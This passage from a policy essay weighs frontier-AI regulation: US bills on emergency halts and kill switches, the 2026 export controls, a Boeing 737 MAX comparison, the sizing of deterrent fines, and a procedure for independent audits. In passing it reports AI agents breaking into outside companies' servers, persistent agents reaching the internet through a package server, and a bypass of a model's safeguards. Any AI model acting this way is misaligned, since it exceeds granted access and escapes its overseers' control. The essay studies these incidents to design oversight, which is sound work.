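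An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. This rule against evasion is well thought out, but the protection for developers is less convincing, because the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would conduct the hearing. A developer could therefore wait more than a month before an independent judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. That delay may be acceptable in a real emergency, but it makes the definition of an emergency very important.

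The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. It is pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July text would not let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but her outline of 19 November would (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

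### The kill switch bill and the Senate draft

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on the same day, addresses the more basic question of whether a company can shut down its model. Developers of the most powerful models would have to maintain a working way to do so. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, or to limit the model, in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. That leaves much of the law's scope undecided, but the central requirement is easy to inspect because an official can ask for a shutdown drill.

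In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of "reasonable" precautions and send in government auditors to test products, though Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

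The senators had published no text by mid-September, and their talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz hoped for common ground in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but as of 4 December there was still no consensus on the main ideas, which include kill switches, federal safety standards and continuous outside evaluation (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Democrats will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

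### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

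The department barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models were back by 1 July, almost three weeks after the suspension began.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that such actions amount to licensing in practice. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Anthropic lost its best products overnight after releasing a model the government was unhappy with, which gave other companies good reason to ask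 before a release, even if no law requires it. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A system of this kind has most of the drawbacks of licensing and few of its protections. A licensing statute would normally set out what companies had to prove, how long the decision could take and where they could appeal. The FRONTIER Act would partly prevent such a system by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid that clause by citing another reason, such as national security.

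### Whether existing law is enough

President Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, Reuters reported. He has encouraged the industry to police itself. The June episode supports his first point, since the Commerce Department took two models off the market quickly and without new legislation. The FTC and state attorneys general have also begun inquiries under their ordinary powers. New laws take time and may contain mistakes that last for years.

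Two days later, 20 organisations answered in a letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. They also asked Congress to let states add stricter rules.

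The groups are right about the main weakness of existing law. Export controls and consumer protection law were not written for this problem, and neither lets officials regularly see what happens inside a developer. That is why the government could act against a released model in June but had no part in OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July. The letter is less helpful on what the binding standards should require, which is the harder problem while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Lawmakers can grant powers to get information and to stop an emergency before experts agree, because neither power depends on a complete set of rules.

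### How delegation failed at Boeing

A regulator can have all four powers and still fail, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of Boeing's design work on the FAA's behalf. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about these changes, and the FAA had delegated approval of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and considered the result catastrophic,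 but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA could have grounded the fleet but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China and the EU had acted.

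The FAA had good reasons to delegate. American aviation had become very safe while companies did much of their own checking, and the FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and 1.8 billion dollars. Its mistake was to delegate judgement on a new and critical system before its own experts understood it, and to rely on Boeing's employees to report bad news. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegated staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Congress has since limited what the FAA can delegate on critical systems.

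The months between the crashes are just as important for designing a power to halt, because the FAA already had that power and an estimate of the danger. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It would require an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government would license to assess developers, to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but it would set no deadline for the Secretary to respond. A drafter could require a written answer within a few days, with reasons if the Secretary decides not to act.

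### Other ways a regulator can fail

AI regulators will probably find it even harder than the FAA to hire experts, because the companies they oversee want the same people and can usually pay them more. A regulator that accepts companies' test results without ever repeating a test may be short of experts. Licensed outside assessors could help. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called federal third-party evaluation a very good way to build capacity. But the Boeing case suggests that a regulator needs enough experts of its own to know when an assessor is wrong.

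Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the European Commission before their incidents became public. That was responsible, but Anthropic had not yet found its fourth incident, so an official relying on its briefing would not have known about it either. Access to the original records, and a safe way for employees to contact them, would let officials check what companies say.

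Capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and a pattern of such decisions is probably the clearest warning sign. The Commerce Department, which would hold the FRONTIER Act's powers, already faces similar questions. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer his department had investigated for suspected smuggling. The department says it followed proper procedure, and the inquiry may find nothing wrong. But under the bill, the Secretary could refuse to halt a model even if the Under Secretary recommended doing so.

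The same official could also halt a model for political reasons. The bill would require a written finding, publication of final orders and notice to Congress within three days. These requirements would make abuse easier to spot, but an Under Secretary with a fixed term and a veto over orders would be a better safeguard. Political pressure can also come from abroad. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so Commission officials have to consider a trade dispute as well as the evidence.

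The most visible failure so far is slowness. The Commission received the companies' replies 126 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI had shelved one new model and released another. A careful inquiry may well need that long, but a regulator also needs a faster way to prevent the next incident.

### The early release, day by day

Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model on day 0, although its safety team will not be ready until day 90. In the EU, it would not need permission. The AI Office could request information on day 1. The office sent its first formal requests in August and received replies in November. At that pace, the developer's answers would arrive on day 88. If the wait is counted from mid-October, when Virkkunen confirmed the inquiries, it would be about six weeks. Either way, customers would have the model long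 before officials could assess the warning.

The FRONTIER Act would allow much faster action if an IVO saw the warning and concluded on day 0 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The table assumes that the IVO and the developer use all the time they have, and that the Secretary issues each order as soon as possible.

| Day | Step under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| 3 | The IVO refers the matter, and the Secretary suspends the model with a provisional order |
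| 13 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last day allowed |
| 43 | The Secretary rejects the challenge and issues a final order |
| 90 | The safety team finishes, and the developer applies to have the order lifted |
| 104 | Last day for the Secretary to answer the application |
| 133 | The final order lapses if the Secretary has neither lifted nor renewed it |

The two orders would last long enough to cover the safety team's 90 days, but the Secretary might have no legal basis for the first. Unfinished testing is a good reason to delay a release, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. The Secretary would have a strong case if the warning described a specific route to a biological weapon, though the developer would probably win if the warning only listed unfinished tests.

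A narrower power would fit this case better. The law could require developers to send the regulator their safety team's latest written assessment 30 days before a release, and let the regulator delay the release for up to 90 days if important tests were unfinished. Officials would then see the warning in time to stop the release, without having to prove that disaster was close. A mistaken 90-day delay would cost the developer about 490 million dollars in sales.

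## Setting a company fine that is more than a running cost

Unlike a regulator's order, a fine leaves the decision with the company but is meant to make the wrong choice unprofitable. Its effect depends on how much the company stands to gain, how large the fine is, and how likely the company is to have to pay it. Most fines now in law or before Congress are too small to change a decision that is worth a lot to one of the largest AI developers.

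### How large a fine has to be

The standard calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats breaking the law as a choice with costs and benefits. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule and pays a fine F with probability p. Its expected fine is p × F, so on average it comes out ahead by:

G − (p × F)

A company that cares only about money will obey the rule when the expected fine is greater than the gain from breaking it. If G is the gain, F is the fine and p is the chance of being caught and fined, then p × F must be greater than G, so F must be greater than G/p. If the authorities catch and fine one offender in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

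A fine of that size makes breaking the rule unprofitable. A legislature could instead want the company to break the rule only when its gain exceeds the harm to other people, H. The expected fine should then equal the harm, so F must equal H/p. This approach accepts that some breaches will go ahead. Becker took a similar view of crime in general. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Becker reasoned that fighting crime is costly too, so society's total loss is smallest at some level of crime above zero.

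The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should charge a price for conduct when they can measure its harm, and impose a sanction when they know more about how people ought to behave than about the harm. Frontier AI fits the second case, because nobody can credibly estimate the expected harm from releasing a model 90 days early, but a legislature can require the company to finish its tests. The company also gains more from an early release than society does, because some of the money comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor. So the fine should normally be large enough to wipe out the company's gain, and larger if the likely harm exceeds that gain.

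### The price of releasing early

Applying the formula to the invented developer requires two assumptions. The first is that releasing the model 90 days early is worth $2 billion. This figure is higher than the $490 million in forgone sales estimated earlier because being first could also win long contracts and raise the company's value to investors.

The second assumption is that p is 0.3. If the authorities have a 60 per cent chance of learning of the safety team's warning, a 70 per cent chance of then bringing a case, and a 70 per cent chance of winning it, the probability of a fine is about 30 per cent. These figures are illustrative because there are too few cases against AI developers to estimate them.

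The table also assumes that the early release breaks each law once, that the breach lasts 90 days, and that the company pays the maximum. For a company that defies an order, p is close to 1, because the authorities already know who received the order and what it required.

| Law | Maximum fine | Total over 90 days | Expected fine | Share of the $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $600 million | $180 million | 9% |
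| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $300,000 | 0.015% |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | $300,000 | 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | $300,000 | 0.015% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | $27 million | 1.4% |
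| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $900 million | $900 million | 45% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million per day | $180 million | $54 million | 2.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million per day | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 90% |

None of these fines would make the early release unprofitable. At a probability of 0.3, the fine would have to exceed about $6.7 billion, a third of the developer's yearly revenue.

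The fine needed to cancel the gain varies considerably with the assumptions, as the next table shows. The top row uses the earlier estimate of forgone sales, and the bottom row uses the company's total sales over 90 days.

| Company's gain | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million | $4.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $540 million |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | $6.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
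| $4.9 billion | $49 billion | $16 billion | $5.4 billion |

The EU's maximum fine of $600 million is large enough in only one of the nine cases, where the gain is small and a fine is almost certain. So a drafter who thinks $2 billion is too high can cut it by three quarters and still find the current maximums too low.

Delay weakens a fine further. If the company pays three years later and could have earned 10 per cent a year on the money, the EU's expected fine of $180 million is worth about $135 million on the day the company decides. Managers who expect to leave before then may discount it even more.

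### What the maximums cover

Besides setting a maximum fine, a law has to define what counts as a violation and how to count violations. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that a company acted intentionally or negligently, and to give it a hearing. The Commission can also fine a company that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model, so concealing the safety team's warning from an official would be a separate breach. But the 3 per cent applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which could make the maximum much lower for a fast-growing company, and fast growth is common in this industry. If the invented developer had doubled its revenue to reach $20 billion, its maximum fine would be $300 million instead of $600 million.

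California's law covers the right conduct, but its fines are very low. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework, misleads the public about it, or doesn't report a serious incident. The law sets no daily fine, and the invented developer takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

California and New York both started with higher maximum fines. Legislators lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million during drafting, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same two maximums for the law that Illinois signed. The cuts made little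 difference for a company of this size. Even a $30 million fine, at a probability of 0.3, would have an expected cost of $9 million, less than half a per cent of the gain.

These low figures can reasonably be defended because the state laws are largely about transparency, and a million dollars is enough for a late report or a badly completed form. But the same ceiling applies when a company knowingly ignores its own safety rules, which is far more serious. A better law would set separate maximum fines for the two kinds of breach. New York partly does this. The text from the New York State Senate sets a much smaller fine, $1,000 a day, for failing to file a statement about who owns and runs the company. The version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same daily figure.

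The federal bills count each day as a new violation, which is an improvement. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. That would make it harder for a developer to escape a fine by persuading a single federal official not to act, so p should rise.

But the FRONTIER Act sets no specific penalty for failing to make the corrections that an IVO recommends. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not answering its reports. A developer could describe what it intended to do, receive the IVO's opinion that this was inadequate, and owe nothing under that part of the bill, though it could still be fined if it had also broken its own framework.

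The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the highest rates in the table but would not penalise an early release as such. The $2 million rate is for breaches such as having no working way to shut a model down. The $20 million rate applies only after the government has ordered a company to act, which it can do only after a serious incident outside structured testing.

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill reverses the usual approach by setting a minimum fine. Developers who deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The minimum would prevent officials from settling for a token amount. It would still be a weak deterrent here if judges treated it as the normal fine, because 90 days would again come to $90 million.

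### The deterrence trap

Raising a fine costs a government almost nothing, while catching more companies takes investigators, access to records and time in court. But larger fines can make up for a low chance of being caught only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. The legal scholar John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981). In his example, a company with $10 million in wealth can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8 per cent, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have, and no fine can deter the company at any chance below 10 per cent.

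In general, fines stop deterring a company when p is smaller than its gain divided by its wealth. Suppose investors value the invented developer at $300 billion, or 15 times its yearly revenue. A large enough fine could then deter it from pursuing a $2 billion gain whenever p was above about 0.7 per cent. The company could pay $6.7 billion, though it might have to borrow or sell shares. Fines on such a company are therefore too small because legislatures have set the maximums far below what it could pay, not because of the deterrence trap.

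A fine meant to make a company pay for a disaster may have to be larger than the company's value. Suppose an early release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and the authorities succeed in 30 per cent of cases. If the company is fined only after a disaster, the fine has to be $333 billion, which is more than the company is worth. If it is instead fined for breaking the rule against early release, whether or not a disaster follows, the fine can be based on the expected harm of $1 billion. It is then about $3.3 billion, which the company could pay.

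This is a strong argument for attaching fines to the decision rather than waiting for the damage. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) reached a related conclusion about lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed. Having to pay compensation cannot give a company enough reason to avoid harms larger than its own value, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms. They would keep such lawsuits, partly because an industry can capture a single agency more easily than the courts, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

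Fines can deter larger risks if they punish the decision to release, but there is still a limit. If a release had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fine for it would still have to be $333 billion. For risks of that size, a legislature needs a way to stop the company, such as an emergency order.

### What fines have done in practice

The best-known large fine on a technology company is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019 for breaking an earlier order on user privacy. The fine was about 9 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue and 23 per cent of its profit. As a share of revenue, it was three times the maximum in the EU's AI Act. Yet Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 per cent when news of the settlement came out on 12 July, which added about $10 billion, or twice the fine, to the company's value.

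Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the share price already reflected much of the cost, and the settlement ended months of uncertainty. The rise therefore does not prove that the fine was painless, though critics often cite it as proof. It does suggest that investors did not expect the other terms, including a new privacy committee of the board, to hurt the business much. We can learn little from it about whether the fine improved Facebook's conduct.

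A small fine can make conduct worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late, while the other four did not. Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

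One explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the staff to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and company boards may not respond as parents did. Still, safety teams inside AI companies rely partly on colleagues feeling that some actions are unacceptable. If a manager can treat a $1 million fine as one more expense of an early release, the fine could weaken that feeling without being a real deterrent.

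The evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, 2005) found that an additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Official warnings and other sanctions without a payment had no detectable effect.

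The mills that had paid nothing presumably changed their behaviour because their estimate of p, the probability of a fine, had risen. A fine should have the same effect on frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them and each would closely study a fine on a competitor. But American mills must regularly measure their discharges and report them to the authorities, so the regulator usually knows when one has broken its limit. No one outside an AI company receives similar reports of safety warnings that managers ignored.

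Companies also fear losing customers, which can make a modest fine more effective than it looks, depending on who was harmed. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as they paid in legal penalties. For companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that the fall in share value was about the size of the legal penalty, with little sign of further loss. This is probably because investors stop trusting a company that lied to them, while customers may keep buying from one whose pollution harmed other people.

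An AI developer whose model leaks its customers' data is in the first position. One whose agents break into an outside company's servers is closer to the second, so the fine has to provide most of the deterrence.

### Who ends up paying

A fine can hurt employees and customers as well as shareholders. Coffee objected in 1981 that corporate punishment also harms people who did nothing wrong. Employees may lose their jobs if the company cuts spending. Customers may pay higher prices if every developer expects regular fines, because all of them can then build the cost into their prices. A company in a competitive market can't easily raise its prices to recover a fine that its rivals didn't have to pay.

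The managers who approved the release may bear very little of the fine. Suppose one of them owns 0.1 per cent of the invented developer. A $600 million fine would reduce the value of that stake by about $600,000, while a $2 billion gain would increase it by about $2 million. The manager would also receive any bonus for meeting the launch date. A founder with 10 per cent would lose $60 million to the fine but gain $200 million from the early release.

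Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls company penalties "just another line item" and wants leaders to be personally liable. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he would bear part of the cost of a fine on either company. That makes his view harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry, though he is also asking for the cost to fall on leaders instead.

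Facebook paid $5 billion in its settlement, but the agreement released its officers and directors from claims that they had broken the earlier order. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully directed a breach of an emergency order. A manager who released a model early when no order was in force would face no comparable penalty.

A less drastic option is to let a company subtract from its fine any pay it recovers from staff involved in the offence. The US Justice Department began a pilot programme in 2023 that does this for corporate crime. The same arrangement could work for AI fines, and it would give shareholders a reason to pursue the managers responsible. A company can recover pay this way only if its employment contracts allow it, so the law would have to require such terms in advance.

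### Better ways to take the money

A daily fine gives a company a reason to end a breach quickly, an advantage that the totals in the table don't show. Once a company has paid a single fixed fine, it can continue the breach at no extra cost. To cancel a $2 billion gain from a 90-day breach when the probability of being fined is 0.3, the daily fine would have to be about $74 million. It should run from the day the breach begins. If it runs only from the day officials notify the company, the company pays nothing for the days before they discover the breach.

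A fine set as a percentage of turnover adjusts to the size of the company and doesn't lose value through inflation. EU competition law caps fines at 10 per cent of turnover, which would be $2 billion for the invented developer. With the same probability of being fined, the expected fine would be $600 million, or 30 per cent of the gain. Turnover is a poor guide for a young company with a dangerous model and hardly any sales, so the AI Act's alternative of a fixed sum is sensible. But that sum, €15 million, is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

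Turnover also has no direct connection with what the company gained by breaking the rule. A court can take the gain itself, which lawyers call disgorgement. Disgorgement alone cannot deter a company that expects to escape most of the time. If the probability of being caught is 0.3, the company keeps the gain in seven cases out of ten and in the other three ends up roughly where it would have been if it had obeyed.

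For the expected fine to exceed the company's gain, the fine itself must therefore be more than 1/p times the gain, where p is the chance of being fined. A US federal criminal statute allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain or the victims' loss, and private plaintiffs in American competition cases can recover three times their damages. In the invented case, where p is 30 per cent, the expected fine would be 60 per cent of the gain if the fine were twice the gain, and 90 per cent if it were three times. A ceiling of four times the gain, or $8 billion, would be enough.

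The gain would be hard to measure in practice. The company would argue that it would have won most of the same customers 90 days later, and the best evidence would be in its own sales forecasts. An American regulator would also need clear authority from Congress. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not make companies give up such gains under a provision it had relied on for decades.

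Sometimes the most valuable thing a company gains from breaking the rules is the model itself. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete photos it had kept improperly and the facial-recognition models it had built with them. Deletion takes away the advantage directly, without anyone having to estimate profits. It suits cases where a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, or in breach of a ban.

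Deletion would be excessive for the early release. The model might be safe to sell after 90 more days of work, and deleting it would also hurt customers who had built products on it. A court could instead suspend sales until the tests were finished and make the company give up what it had earned from the early sales.

Coffee's own answer to the deterrence trap was a fine paid in shares. The company would issue new shares worth the amount of the fine and give them to a fund for victims of crime. If the hypothetical developer is worth $300 billion, a fine of $6.7 billion would give the fund about 2 per cent of the company. No cash would leave the business, so it could keep paying its staff, including its safety researchers. Any shares or options that managers own would lose value along with other shareholders' holdings.

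This idea has remained mostly academic, and it has some drawbacks. Many AI companies have no public share price, so the government and the company would argue about what the shares were worth. A government that held the shares for long would profit from the success of a company it was supposed to regulate, so the fund should have to sell them within a fixed time. An equity fine can't exceed the company's value, though it can come much closer to that value than a cash fine can without bankrupting the company.

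Finally, a court can order a company to obey. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would have to issue an injunction once the Attorney General had shown that a company had defied an emergency order or was about to. The government would not have to prove that money could not repair the damage, as it normally must. The 45 per cent in the table therefore understates the pressure on a company that defies an order, because the company would probably not get 90 days in which to keep paying $10 million a day, and judges can punish people who disobey an injunction. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for financial penalties.

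### When a fine is too large

Fines can also be high enough to do damage, because investigators make mistakes and companies have to allow for them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will wrongly impose the $6.7 billion fine on a developer that followed the rules, that developer faces an expected cost of about $333 million. It might then delay a safe and useful model for months. Smaller developers, which could not survive one such mistake, might leave the market to their largest competitors.

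This is a reason to reserve the largest fines for conduct that is easy to recognise and hard to commit by accident, such as releasing a model after the head of safety has refused in writing to approve it. Misjudging how well a new safeguard will work does not fit that description, because careful people will sometimes get that wrong. If a law imposed its maximum fine for both, a company that had made an honest mistake would also have no further reason to avoid a deliberate breach.

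The fine could also deter the company from looking for safety problems and recording them. In the invented case, the safety team's written warning is the best evidence against management. If that document could cost the company billions, its lawyers may advise the team to discuss problems only by telephone. Drafters can reduce this risk by making it a separate offence to release a model without a written safety assessment, with a fine at least as large as the one for releasing a model despite a bad assessment.

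The same problem affects incidents that only the company can discover. A company that reports its own breach is certain to pay, so it will come forward only if the reduced fine is smaller than the expected fine for keeping quiet. If the full fine is $6.7 billion and the probability of being caught is 0.3, the reduced fine has to be less than $2 billion. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that such a discount need not weaken deterrence, because the fine a company expects when deciding whether to break the rule stays almost the same.

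The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether a company volunteered the information and whether it had tried in good faith to comply, but it doesn't say how much either should reduce the fine. The reduction for volunteering information may have to be very large. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-ins by its models, so the chance of anyone else discovering them was probably low. If that chance was 5 per cent, a company facing a $6.7 billion fine would save money on average by keeping quiet unless the fine for reporting was below about $333 million.

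## Commissioning an independent audit of an AI company

A fine can deter a company only if someone outside it is likely to learn what it did. An independent audit makes discovery more likely and can also uncover a problem before anyone is hurt. But people use the word "audit" for anything from a few days of testing one model to years of access to a company's records. A regulator, customer, insurer or company board that commissions an audit first has to decide which kind it needs.

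### Seven steps

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but they are frank about how little most present assessments can establish. Their recommendations fit into a procedure of seven steps:

1. Choose the question. "Is this company safe?" is too vague to answer, but "Did the company follow its release rules for this model?" has an answer.
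2. Choose the criteria, which are the rules or thresholds the auditor will apply. They can come from a law, a published standard, the company's safety framework or the auditor.
3. Appoint the auditor. Few organisations have experts in AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, so a lead auditor may need to hire specialists while remaining responsible for the result.
4. Fix access in writing. The contract should list the systems, records and staff the auditor may see, how much time and computing power the auditor will have, and who settles disputes.
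5. Gather evidence. The auditor tests models, reads records and interviews staff. The company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next ones.
6. Report. The auditor states what the audit covered, what it found and how certain the findings are. The company may correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.
7. Follow up. The company gets a deadline for fixing each fault, and the auditor checks the repairs. The conclusions expire once the model or the company has changed enough to undermine them.

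The company and the auditor should settle the criteria before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose ones that the company passes. The contract should also specify what happens if the company withholds something. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow.

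### Following the rules or having good ones

Suppose a safety framework requires the company to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test, recorded the result and then acted as the framework requires. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor asks whether the test would have caught a dangerous model and whether the company set the right threshold.

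It is easier to establish whether a company complies with its safety rules than whether those rules are adequate, and two competent auditors with the same records should usually agree about compliance. But a company can pass a compliance audit because its rules are weak, or fail one over a small lapse because they are strict. An adequacy assessment is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends more on the assessor's judgement because experts have not agreed on how safe a frontier model has to be. A buyer who can afford only one should choose the adequacy assessment if the company wrote its own rules. A compliance audit makes sense if the rules are demanding and someone else wrote them.

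People also disagree about whether the law should require audits. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who fears that companies will commission tests for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. It also quotes Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy a law. Both concerns are plausible, but the second is easier to fix because legislators can raise a minimum that proves too low. Without a legal requirement, a company may never commission an audit, leaving nothing to learn from.

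### Testing a model or examining a company

An evaluator tests a model by giving it questions or tasks and studying what it does. A company audit also covers who decides on releases, how staff guard the models and how the company responds to warnings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the danger. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

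An auditor may test the company's best-known product while a riskier model runs internally. A test of OpenAI's products, for example, would have missed the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The company may also change a system after the test, for example by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter. Parts that look safe separately can be dangerous together, as when OpenAI's persistent agents found they could reach the internet through a server meant for software packages. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights insecurely, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

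The auditor examines the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The auditor checks the hardware because a company that can't account for a large share of its computing power may have trained a model that it has not disclosed.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broad social changes such as the gradual loss of skills. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier systems or did not cause very significant harm. This is a fair check against known harms, but it cannot test whether the list covers kinds of disaster that have not happened yet.

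### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The level describes how confident readers can be in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An audit at level 3 could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are their loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss |
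|---|---|---|---|---|
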